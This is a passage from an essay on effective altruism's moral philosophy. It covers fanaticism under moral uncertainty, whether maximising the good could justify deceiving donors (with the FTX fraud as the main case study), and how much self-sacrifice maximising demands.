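The other standard solution replaces the common scale by rescaling each theory's scores before averaging, so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Two theories held with equal confidence then have equal influence, and higher stakes under one theory do not give it more.

But rescaling also removes real differences in stakes. Baker imagines someone evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. After rescaling, this person has as much reason to spend time bowling and drinking white Russians as helping people in extreme poverty.

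The problem is clearer still in the fundraiser's choice, which has only two options. Rescaling gives any theory that prefers one of them scores of 1 and −1, whatever the original numbers were. The lie therefore scores 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, whether it saves one life or 100. Rescaling stops the 0.1 per cent theory from determining the fundraiser's choice, but it also removes the restraint that hedging was supposed to provide.

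Despite this, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same method to solve another problem. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent confident in utilitarianism but gives 0.01 per cent to a view on which nobody can compare one person's wellbeing with another's. They can save 100 lives or prevent a different person's headache. If they consider every way of putting numbers on the second view, some will give preventing the headache so much weight that neither option comes out better overall. Rescaling limits the influence of those numbers, so saving the lives comes out better. If Baker is right about rescaling, this solution has a serious drawback.

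### Removing the extremes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the common scale but average the scores differently. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning building can deal with only one of two rooms before human firefighters arrive. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside.

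| Theory | Confidence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. The deontological theory favours the right room because it includes a strong duty to rescue someone in obvious and immediate danger. The robot chooses the right room, even though its designers have almost no confidence in the deontological theory.

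Szabo and colleagues define how fanatical a rule is by the smallest amount of confidence that new theories would need to dictate its ranking of the options. A rule is fanatical at 10 per cent, for example, if for any set of theories and options one could add new theories, with a combined confidence of at most 10 per cent, that would dictate the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small.

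The same is true of choosing the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, since that rule doesn't account for how confident we are in each theory. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay who works in operations research recommended a similar caution, which protects against the worst case within a chosen range of assumptions. The proof suggests that such caution is only as sensible as the range, since a single very pessimistic theory within it can determine the choice.

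The paper proposes two alternatives. A trimmed mean discards the theories that give an option its lowest and highest scores, up to a set amount of confidence at each end, and averages the rest. With 10 per cent trimming, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. The weighted median takes the middle score, with at most half of one's confidence in theories that score the option higher and at most half in theories that score it lower. The robot also goes left under this method.

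Szabo and colleagues prove that no group of theories with less than half of one's confidence can control the median in this way. But once a single theory has more than half, the others have no effect on the median, however high their stakes. The trimmed mean protects against domination only up to the amount trimmed. With 10 per cent trimming, a theory held with 9 per cent confidence may have no influence, while one held with 11 per cent can still dominate by raising the stakes. Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise, but do not specify how much.

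### Following a favourite theory or holding a parliament

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. This prevents far-fetched theories from dominating the decision and avoids comparing scores between theories. However, the rule ignores how much is at stake, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the answer can depend on how you count theories. In their example, Sophie could kill one person to save ten. She is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40 per cent confident in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 30 per cent. Both forms permit the killing, but the theory she finds most credible is now the one that forbids it.

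Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answered that two theories count as one if you are certain they will never disagree in any situation you face. But most theories have many versions that disagree in a few rare cases. Someone who gives 1 per cent of their confidence to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2 per cent to utilitarianism would have to follow utilitarianism, even though 98 per cent of their confidence is in prioritarianism. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it still ignores the stakes. It rules out Susan's safe option, which is certain to be slightly wrong.

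The moral parliament, which Toby Newberry and Ord developed in 2021, is meant to reflect both your confidence in each theory and what is at stake under it. As Baker summarises it, you imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates debate and bargain, and you do what they agree on. If the fundraiser's parliament had 1,000 seats, the theory with a million units at stake would have one. Its delegate could offer to support the others on every other issue but could not outvote them. The 200 delegates who oppose lying could give way on which charities to fund in return for a ban on lies that save only one life. The utilitarians might accept, but they would want far more in return for a ban on lies that save 100.

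The main drawback is that the result depends on the parliament's voting rule and agenda, which someone must choose to get a definite answer. If the parliament decides by simple majority, the utilitarians already have enough votes and no reason to bargain. If it considers only one decision, the minority has nothing to trade.

The table applies each rule to the undiscovered lie. In the last column, the third theory forbids lying, and its 0.1 per cent comes out of utilitarianism's share.

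| Rule | Lie saves 1 life | Lie saves 100 lives | Lie saves 100 lives, with the third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Tell the truth | Lie | Tell the truth |
| Rescaled scores | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Trimmed mean (10%) | Tell the truth | Lie | Lie |
| Median | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Favourite theory | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Moral parliament | Depends on the bargain | Depends on the bargain | Depends on the bargain |

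Rescaling, the median and the favourite theory stop the third theory from dominating the decision, but they would let someone with 80 per cent confidence in utilitarianism lie whenever it saves a life. The trimmed mean avoids both problems here only because the theory against lying has more than 10 per cent of the fundraiser's confidence. With 25 per cent trimming, it would recommend the lie in every column.

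### Whether fanaticism wins under uncertainty

One response is to accept the takeover. Baker warns that this would make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, and would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism in search of ever larger infinities. In December 2025 Bentham's Bulldog nevertheless argued that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as fanatics. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that value has a ceiling, and consider three prizes:

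- A: 50,000 units of value, if value has a ceiling.
- B: 10 billion units, if it has no ceiling.
- C: a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value, if it has no ceiling.

Option A offers a substantial chance of an ordinary good, option B offers the same chance of a far greater good, and option C offers a minute chance of infinite value. B seems better than A, and C is better than B for anyone who maximises expected value when there is no ceiling on value. By transitivity, C is better than A. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to people who ignore small risks and to those who think fanaticism is very probably false. To resist it, they would have to give up transitivity or prefer A to B.

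Michael O'Connor replied that value can't be counted the way objects can, and that he saw no reason to think different theories measure it on the same scale. Two apples and two pears, he argued, don't add up to four units of anything. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument requires only that outcomes can be ranked. It is enough that creating 10,000 happy people, if value has a ceiling, is less good than creating ten trillion, if it has none, and that the latter is less good than a tiny chance of creating infinitely many.

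This answer needs no units, but it still ranks a prize on one theory against a prize on another, and O'Connor had given reasons to doubt such rankings. The argument is much stronger against people who accept a common scale, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do. Whatever fixed exchange rate they choose, a large enough prize on the theory without a ceiling will outweigh any prize on the theory with one.

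Bentham's Bulldog briefly considered whether a similar argument could show that deontology matters more than consequentialism, and could not construct one, because the two theories value different kinds of things. But Baker notes that it is natural to interpret an absolute prohibition as meaning that the forbidden act is infinitely bad. If the fundraiser gives some credence to an absolute ban on lying, and some to a theory on which the lie has a tiny chance of producing infinite value, they cannot use expected choiceworthiness to decide whether to lie.

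## Whether maximising the good justifies dishonesty

A person who has decided to maximise the good, with or without hedging, still needs to know whether that ever means lying. The case for the fundraiser's misleading leaflet goes like this:

1. The lie will bring in more money than the truth.
2. The extra money will do more good than the lie does harm.
3. An act is right if it has the best expected results.
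4. So the fundraiser should tell the lie.

People who treat honesty as a side constraint reject the third step. A maximiser accepts it, but can still dispute the first two.

The example is realistic. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that he used to see advertisements claiming that about 20 cents could save a child's life. That was usually the price of the vaccine alone. It left out the cost of the syringe and of sending a health worker to the village, and didn't account for how many children a charity must vaccinate to prevent one death.

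### What a lie costs

With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the misleading leaflet was expected to save 12.4 lives and the honest one ten, but only for a single campaign. Suppose instead the charity plans one campaign a year for ten years, and exposure would reduce the lives it saves to two a year from then on.

| Plan | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Honest leaflet every year | 100 |
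| Misleading leaflet in the first year only | 88 |
| Misleading leaflet every year, with a 20% chance of exposure each time | 66 |

Lying once now looks worse than never lying, because exposure would ruin nine later campaigns as well. The lie would be worth telling only if the chance of exposure were below about 6 per cent, so a fundraiser who guesses 1 per cent will still favour it.

The false figure can do harm even if no donor finds out. The designer and the accountant will probably know that it is false, and may conclude that the charity's other figures need not be accurate either. The fundraiser may repeat the low figure so often that they come to believe it, and then use it when advising the charity on where to spend its money.

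Some of the money a charity raises through dishonesty would otherwise have gone to other charities. Suppose the charity needs $5,000 to save a life but claims to need $3,000, while an honest rival needs $4,000. A donor who compares the two figures and moves $20,000 from the rival to the dishonest charity saves four people instead of five. Effective altruists are especially vulnerable to this kind of harm because they choose charities by comparing such figures.

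### If one member in five would deceive

Karnofsky thinks it is unclear whether utilitarianism recommends honesty, and expects people who tried to work it out to disagree. Suppose that 80 per cent of the utilitarians in effective altruism decided that their theory supports honesty and integrity, and 20 per cent decided that it does not. He thinks the community would then be noticeably dishonest compared with similar groups. He adds that honesty works better where it is common, so the behaviour of the 20 per cent might change the calculation for everyone else.

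For example, suppose one member in five is deceitful, and a grant does one unit of good if it goes to an honest member but five units of harm if it goes to a deceitful one. If a donor cannot tell them apart, each grant has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the donor should fund nobody. The honest majority then loses money it would have used well. The donor should start giving again only when fewer than one member in six is deceitful.

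Members who tell the truth because they think lying is wrong have no reason to change, but those who do it to earn trust no longer earn it, and would lose little by lying now that donors already suspect them. Some of them may join the 20 per cent, which would give donors even more reason to stay away.

The 80/20 split is hypothetical, and Karnofsky thought in 2022 that effective altruists tended to have unusually high integrity. One possible explanation he mentioned is that people who care about acting on their principles find both utilitarianism and honesty attractive.

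Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was less confident after FTX collapsed. He still thought the typical effective altruist was probably more trustworthy than average, but he decided to act as if they were not, because a minority seemed more likely to deceive and he could not easily tell who belonged to it. He suggested assuming that more than 1 per cent of the people the movement attracts are dangerous. At 1 per cent, the donor in the example should still make grants, since each is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 units. A minority that small does most of its damage when one member controls a great deal of money.

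### Whether outsiders can trust someone who calculates

A consequentialist might reply that people can trust someone whose honesty rests on calculation, as long as that person calculates well. Lies tend to come out, and a good reputation is worth more than almost anything a single lie could gain. A donor could therefore rely on a competent maximiser much as a customer relies on a shopkeeper who gives the right change to keep customers coming back.

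A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep customers loses that motive on the day before the shop closes for good. Similarly, donors most need to trust a maximiser when lying would serve the maximiser's aims, and that is when the maximiser might lie. Donors cannot see the maximiser's estimates of a lie's benefits and its chance of discovery. Asking doesn't help, because a maximiser who had decided to lie would give the same reassurance as one who had not. A long record of honesty in small matters is also weak evidence, since someone saving their credibility for one enormous lie would have the same record.

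Maximisers can become people who don't calculate whether to be honest. Ord recommends integrity, which he describes as the equivalent of honesty for actions. Others can rely on you not to betray them even when you could. He also recommends earnestness, which means letting people see that you simply want to help. He half-seriously suggests avoiding poker and other bluffing games, so that you don't practise deceiving people. A poker face might occasionally do some good, for example by persuading a company to treat farm animals better, but Ord thinks people who are visibly bad at lying gain more from being trusted.

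This would give outsiders some evidence to judge by, at least face to face. Ord admits that it is harder on social media, where readers know little about the writer. It also requires giving up the option of lying in an emergency. A person who privately keeps that option may still look earnest, but does not have the disposition that donors want.

### Experiments on trust

In five studies published in 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett told participants how someone else had judged a dilemma about harming one person to benefit several, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Participants saw people who rejected the killing as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a game where the recipient chose how much to return. But when the potential victim was a wounded soldier who had said whether he wanted to live or die, participants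 preferred people who respected his wishes, even if that meant killing him.

Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets independently ran two similar studies and reported the same preference in 2017. They also tested whether people who reject such killings deserve the extra trust. These people contributed more in a game where everyone pays into a common pot, but they were no more cooperative than others in the trust game. The preference may therefore be only partly justified.

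Besides willingness to harm, utilitarian thinking includes impartial concern, which means giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's. In 2018 Guy Kahane and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures the two separately, and found that they were independent in the general public. Willingness to harm was associated with psychopathic traits, and impartial concern with empathy. Among moral philosophers, though, the two attitudes usually went together.

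In four studies with 2,086 participants, published in 2018, Everett and colleagues found that participants consistently distrusted people who approved of harming one person to save many. They reacted less strongly against impartial people, whom they did not want as friends or spouses but did not object to as political leaders.

In the largest test, published in 2021, Everett, Crockett and many collaborators recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read about leaders who took different positions on pandemic dilemmas, such as whether to give younger patients priority for scarce ventilators, and whether to keep medicine for their own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. Of these participants, 17,591 rated how much they trusted the leaders. In a second task, 12,638 voted for a leader to handle a charitable donation, knowing that the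 leader could keep some of the money. On both measures, participants placed less trust in leaders who accepted harming some people to save a greater number, and more trust in leaders who showed impartial concern.

In 2023, however, Bostyn, Subramanya Chandrashekar and Roets varied the details of the dilemmas and found that participants' own views affected whom they trusted more than those details did. Both utilitarians and people who rejected sacrificing one for many trusted those who shared their view. If that is right, a group of utilitarians may trust one another more than outsiders trust them, and may be slower to notice an untrustworthy member.

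None of these experiments concerned lying for a good cause. Participants judged strangers by a single opinion, usually about life and death, and most of the studies measured how much participants trusted the strangers, not how trustworthy the strangers were. The results still suggest that a maximiser can care about everyone equally without alarming people, provided they do not seem willing to harm anyone for the greater good.

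### Acts that are right only in secret

If people distrust those who would break rules for the greater good, a maximiser has a reason to hide that willingness. Sidgwick drew this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought an act might be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because others would copy it in the wrong circumstances or lose faith in useful rules. It might also be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Philosophers call this kind of morality esoteric.

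If nobody ever finds out that the fundraiser's leaflet is misleading, it avoids most of the harms that count against it, since no donor stops giving and no colleague takes it as a precedent. For a utilitarian who counts only happiness, the remaining objection is that the fundraiser may have misjudged the benefits or the risk of discovery.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that knows the real theory and manages everyone else by encouraging them to believe in simpler rules. Those people cannot object to the reasoning, because they never hear it. John Rawls and other philosophers rule out such arrangements by requiring moral principles that people could openly acknowledge to each other.

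In 2010, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public, which is known as esoteric morality. They accept that consequentialism implies this but deny that it is a reason to reject the theory. Openness usually has good results, so it is useful for people to disapprove of secrecy. A consequentialist can therefore explain why esoteric morality makes us uneasy without conceding that the unease shows it is mistaken.

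This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory's followers harder to trust. Suppose a charity's annual report promises that its staff never mislead donors. Staff who accept esoteric morality might print that promise whether or not it was true, so a donor who knew their views would learn nothing from it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended the doctrine in print under their own names, although it works best when few people know who holds it.

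A gap between what someone believes and what they recommend is not always deceptive. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer asks the public to give much less than he thinks they ought to, because he expects a modest request to raise more money. He explains this in the book, so readers can find out his real view.

### The fraud at FTX

MacAskill introduced Sam Bankman-Fried to effective altruism in 2012. Bankman-Fried founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and then in 2019 the exchange FTX. By the end of 2021 FTX was valued at $40 billion, MacAskill told Spencer Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). Bankman-Fried had told MacAskill several times that he would give away about 99 per cent of his wealth, and in 2022 MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to his foundation.

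A bank lends out its deposits, so it can run short if too many customers withdraw at once. That should not happen to an exchange, and Bankman-Fried had assured people that FTX did not work like a bank. In November 2022, after someone leaked an Alameda balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. He had moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda and falsified business records to hide the transactions. The appeals court later wrote that he had used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending customers' funds on property, political donations and investments while telling the public that their money was safe. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she prepared seven versions of a balance sheet for a lender and that Bankman-Fried chose one that concealed how much Alameda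 owed FTX. She and two other executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty.

*Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in 2024 and found that he had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial.

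The appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that it also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order. A judge has refused him a new trial. *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that he had asked for a presidential pardon, but the kind he requested takes effect only after a prisoner has served the sentence, according to *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge* (Hoffman, 2026).

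On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges' reply that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he might return it. The law therefore treats the deception as a wrong in itself. Ord takes the same view of the ethics. Even if one more trade had rescued the company, using the deposits would still have been illegal and, he thinks, immoral. For a strict maximiser, whether it was wrong depends on the odds and the stakes.

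### What Bankman-Fried said about ethics

Bankman-Fried gave conflicting accounts of his ethics. He told MacAskill in 2012 that his parents had raised him as a consequentialist. Before Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a friend shared an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that even a complete consequentialist should follow moral rules, since people are bad at calculating consequences. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would bother to share it.

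At the trial, however, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing on utilitarian grounds did not work. She said he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. A few days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and he answered that a lot of it was.

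Each piece of evidence has a weakness. The comment about Yudkowsky's essay dates from before FTX, and his views may have changed. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoped for a lighter sentence. He sent the messages to Piper just after his company had failed, and said afterwards that he had not meant them for publication. His own testimony is weak evidence, given what Kaplan found about it.

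### Why his motives stay disputed

MacAskill's view changed. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), written within days of the collapse, he said that if FTX had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above ordinary moral constraints. He wondered whether the trial would produce a spreadsheet weighing the pros and cons of fraud. By 2024 he doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation. He had been reading Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, who argues that white-collar criminals seldom weigh up their crimes. They often don't think of their actions as fraud, and their victims are distant, so the harm feels abstract.

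MacAskill did not rule out an indirect role for ethics. People who have done something good sometimes feel entitled to do something bad, which psychologists call moral licensing, though he was unsure how well the experiments on it replicate. Someone planning to give away billions could feel very entitled. Bankman-Fried might also have picked up a habit of paying too little attention to what could go wrong.

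Ord similarly warned against assuming that Bankman-Fried's moral beliefs must explain his crime just because both were unusual. He noted that Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he had heard of effective altruism, though the movement then offered a supportive audience for someone with unusual views about doing good. Ordinary pride and shame were another possible explanation. Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire very young, people trying to do good looked up to him, and he may have been unable to face losing that.

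Both men argue that the fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards. Ord points out that effective altruism already had a surprising amount of money, so each extra dollar did less good than the last, and it made no sense to risk the movement's future for more. This is good evidence that Bankman-Fried was not maximising competently, but he may still have been trying to maximise. Karnofsky worried about people who pursue a single goal and calculate badly, and such a person could easily have made this bet without writing anything down.

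Todd also gives personality more weight than ideas, and thinks that people who blame the ideas do so partly because the ideas are more interesting. But he believes that an overconfident person who is willing to break norms becomes more dangerous with a worldview that encourages them or helps them rationalise what they do. He says that focusing on consequences makes norms less clear, because people can question any rule and small violations seem unimportant. He proposes a simple rule against doing anything that seems clearly wrong by common sense, however much good it might do.

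*SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* puts more weight on the ideas, arguing that Bankman-Fried's philosophy of risk, which also led him to entertain Tyler Cowen's double-or-nothing bet, was key to what happened. By its own account, the essay is based on very little knowledge of how his companies operated, so it shows that the philosophy fits the outcome but not that it caused it.

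One case of fraud cannot establish how much more likely effective altruists are to commit fraud, or whether their ideas are the reason. A commenter on MacAskill's later reflections claimed that effective altruists had committed more than 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. But if a list of the largest frauds contains only about ten cases, FTX alone accounts for the 10 per cent.

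### Character as a multiplier

Effective altruists have usually paid more attention to choosing causes than to character. Ord thinks this is partly reasonable, because the best ways of improving health in poor countries can be thousands of times as cost-effective as others, while nobody is a thousand times as virtuous as anyone else. But he models character as a multiplier on a person's impact, which can be negative, so small differences still matter. He thinks an exceptionally virtuous person might have a multiplier of 3, and Wiblin guessed that 0.3 or 0.4 was typical.

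Suppose that someone in an ordinary career could save ten lives with a multiplier of 1, and that a billionaire donor could save 10,000.

| Character | Ordinary career | Billionaire donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 lives saved | 10,000 lives saved |
| 0.3 | 3 lives saved | 3,000 lives saved |
| −0.2 | 2 lives lost | 2,000 lives lost |

In the table, a movement that helped one founder with a multiplier of −0.2 become a billionaire would cancel out the work of more than 600 typical people in ordinary careers. Ord therefore thinks people who plan to get rich and give the money away need more vetting than those who help others directly, because money can do harm as easily as good.

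People who take big gambles are also more likely to become very rich, as Ord and Wiblin point out, and they may then mistake their luck for judgement. Ord says that being as lucky as one person in 10,000 may be an easier route to extreme success than being as brilliant as one in a million.

The model is more useful for explaining a disaster than for predicting one, because nobody can directly observe a founder's multiplier. Several managers left Alameda in 2018 and described Bankman-Fried as reckless. When his companies flourished, many of them decided they had misjudged him, and some kept their own savings on FTX. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls asking a successful cryptocurrency investor about Bankman-Fried. The investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill blames a halo effect, in which people who saw that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to helping others assumed he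 was also honest.

MacAskill concluded that checks on people's behaviour are a better safeguard than attempts to judge their character. Outsiders could have discovered that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He noted that everyone he had heard from described Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest, but Singh took part in the fraud. If good people can take part in fraud at a badly run company, a person's multiplier depends partly on where they work.

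Greenberg disagreed. He thought that some people would steal with hardly any reason and others would not steal even if they were starving, so the risk depends on character multiplied by incentives. In his view, certain traits might make someone in a position like Bankman-Fried's five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud. He suspected that Bankman-Fried felt little empathy or guilt, and quoted a passage in which Bankman-Fried wrote that his own empathy was fake. MacAskill considered this possible but thought someone could seem emotionally flat for other reasons.

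Even if Greenberg is right, screening for such traits would exclude many honest founders. Suppose one founder in 1,000 commits a major fraud, but one in 100 of those with the worrying traits does. A funder who turned away everyone with the traits would reject 99 honest founders for each fraudster. The funder could instead require all of them to have a proper board.

### Whether ordinary politics is any better

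Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to singling out utilitarians, arguing that people in ordinary politics excuse bad means more readily than utilitarians do. Many voters will forgive a misleading advertisement if it helps to keep the other party out of office, though few of them have ever calculated an expected value. Utilitarian philosophers, by contrast, have spent more than a century explaining why people should hardly ever lie for the greater good. On this view, people become dishonest because they badly want their cause to win, and utilitarians at least notice that breaking a rule needs a justification.

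After FTX collapsed, Todd answered a similar objection, that other ideologies also produce extremists. He agreed, but thought that utilitarianism was more explicit about maximising than most, and that it weakens the usual safeguards because it lets virtues, laws and moral rules give way to the greater good. An environmentalist may lie for the environment, but environmentalism does not normally include the claim that the environment is all that matters and that lying for it is permissible in principle.

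Neither of them had data comparing how often utilitarians and political partisans deceive people, and both claims could be true. A typical utilitarian might be more scrupulous than a typical partisan, while the rare confident, reckless utilitarian finds it easier to justify fraud. The fundraiser could also take little comfort from Alexander's comparison, because donors can give to other charities and will expect more honesty from a charity than from a political party.

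## Whether maximising the good demands extreme self-sacrifice

A fundraiser who tries to do as much good as possible, and never lies to donors, still has to decide how much of their own life to give up. Most people think the fundraiser may go home at six and spend their salary as they like. But a maximiser has no obvious place to stop giving, because somebody else nearly always needs the next hour or dollar more.

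### Giving until it costs as much as it helps

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave the classic argument while refugees were starving in East Bengal:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving away money they would otherwise spend on less important things.
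4. They therefore ought to give, and to keep giving until another gift would cost them something comparable.

Anyone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether the child is 10,000 miles away, or whether millions of other people could help but don't.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at $5,500 for grants made from 2022 to 2024. Suppose a donor has $55,000 a year after tax and gives it away $5,500 at a time.

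| Donation | Income before | Income after | Fall in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $55,000 | $49,500 | 10% |
| 5th | $33,000 | $27,500 | 17% |
| 8th | $16,500 | $11,000 | 33% |
| 9th | $11,000 | $5,500 | 50% |

The donor might give up a holiday to make the first donation and a car to make the fifth. The ninth takes half of what they have left, but it still saves a child's life.

Suppose that halving a person's income for a year does the same harm whatever they started with, and that saving a life is worth as much as preventing w such halvings. When a donor with an income of y gives another dollar, the loss to the donor is equivalent to 1/(y × ln 2) halvings. At $5,500 per life saved, that dollar does as much good as preventing w/5,500 halvings. The donor should stop giving when the two are equal, which happens when their income falls to y = 5,500/(w × ln 2).

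| Value of a life, in halvings of income | Stopping point if a life costs $5,500 | Stopping point if a life costs $55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,900 | $79,000 |
| 10 | $790 | $7,900 |
| 100 | $79 | $790 |

A child who survives may live another 60 years, so 100 is not too high a figure. But nobody can live on $79 a year, so in practice the donor would stop when they could no longer afford the food and rent they need to keep earning. Singer accepted that giving to this point would leave a person nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee. He also offered a more moderate principle, which lets people stop before they sacrifice anything morally significant, but he thought the stronger one was correct.

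The $5,500 estimate could be badly wrong. GiveWell (2017) warns that its figures rest partly on educated guesses and subjective value judgements, and it once found that a published estimate by other researchers was off by a factor of about 100. Even if the true cost were 100 times GiveWell's estimate, a donor who valued saving a life at 100 halvings should keep only $7,900.

One donor is also unlikely to run out of people to help. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, according to GiveWell (2026). In November 2026 Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and its partner Good Ventures committed a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) says that each further dollar does less good as funding grows, but that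 even this sum will not close GiveWell's funding gap.

The same reasoning applies to time. If the donor can earn $30 an hour after tax, 183 hours of overtime will pay to save a life, or half an hour a day for a year. Three hours of overtime in one evening would pay for about a sixtieth of that, equivalent to roughly one year of life for a child who, if saved, would live another 60. An evening off is rarely worth that much to the person who takes it.

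Tiredness limits how much more good people can do by working longer hours. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Singer accepted that people who wear themselves out achieve less, but still concluded that we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

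### Why the demand might be correct

Many people take this conclusion as proof that the argument has gone wrong. Singer replied that most of us are somewhat selfish, so we should expect a true account of our duties to require more than we do. He also thought that what seems unrealistic depends on what other people give, so giving half sounds absurd where giving 5 per cent makes a rich person look generous.

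Some philosophers, including Sidgwick, worried that if moral rules are too demanding, people will stop obeying even the basic ones. Singer thought a general breakdown in moral behaviour unlikely, and pointed out that the worry concerns only what we should require of others. A donor who knows they could give more and still obey the basic rules cannot use this worry as an excuse for giving less.

As the philosopher David Sobel has argued, a theory that lets the donor keep the money also places a heavy burden on the people who go without help. The donor's loss seems more important only if we have already decided that taking something from a person is worse than failing to help them.

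Shelly Kagan developed the most thorough defence of extreme demands in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). He asked what could justify allowing people to do less good than they can. The usual answer, that doing more would require too great a sacrifice, faces the same problem as satisficing, because a sacrifice great enough to excuse someone from saving a stranger would seem to excuse killing one to avoid it. Defenders of ordinary morality therefore need a separate reason for prohibiting harm, and Kagan argued that none of those they offer succeeds. He also suspected that we resist sacrifice partly because we have only a pale understanding of other people's suffering, and that we would be more willing to help if we understood it vividly.

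Kagan's challenge is hard to answer for anyone who rejects extreme self-sacrifice only because it demands too much of the person making it. Someone who already accepts side constraints can reply that harming people and failing to help them are different kinds of act, but they still need to explain why.

### What a saint's life leaves out

Even if morality asks for this much, a person might not want to live that way. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, imagined people whose every action is as morally good as possible. A "Loving Saint" finds happiness in the happiness of others, while a "Rational Saint" wants what everyone else wants but gives it up out of duty. A saint of either kind who spends all their time healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels or learn the oboe. They could not justify the work of making an elaborate meal, and Wolf doubted that they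 could enjoy sarcastic jokes, because they would always be trying to see the best in people.

Wolf considered the reply that saints are unattractive only because they remind us of our own failings. She agreed that this explains some of our discomfort, but argued that skills such as a great cook's are real achievements that people are right to admire. She also wondered whether a saint who could so easily and cheerfully cancel a fishing trip whenever duty called had ever loved fishing.

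Adams (1984), in *Saints*, answered that real saints have rarely been dull and that some joys are known only to them. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, examined the life of the doctor Paul Farmer and found it much less bleak than Wolf's picture. These replies are persuasive about people who love their work, but less so about an accountant who dislikes accounting and does it only to give away the salary.

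A maximiser can agree that music and cooking are good in themselves and still favour donating, because the child whose life a donor saves might also grow up to enjoy them. Wolf's argument therefore doesn't show that Singer is wrong about what people ought to do. She argues that being as morally good as possible is not the best ideal for a human life, so a person may have good reasons not to aim for it, but she does not accuse saints of acting wrongly.

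### George, Jim and the loss of commitment

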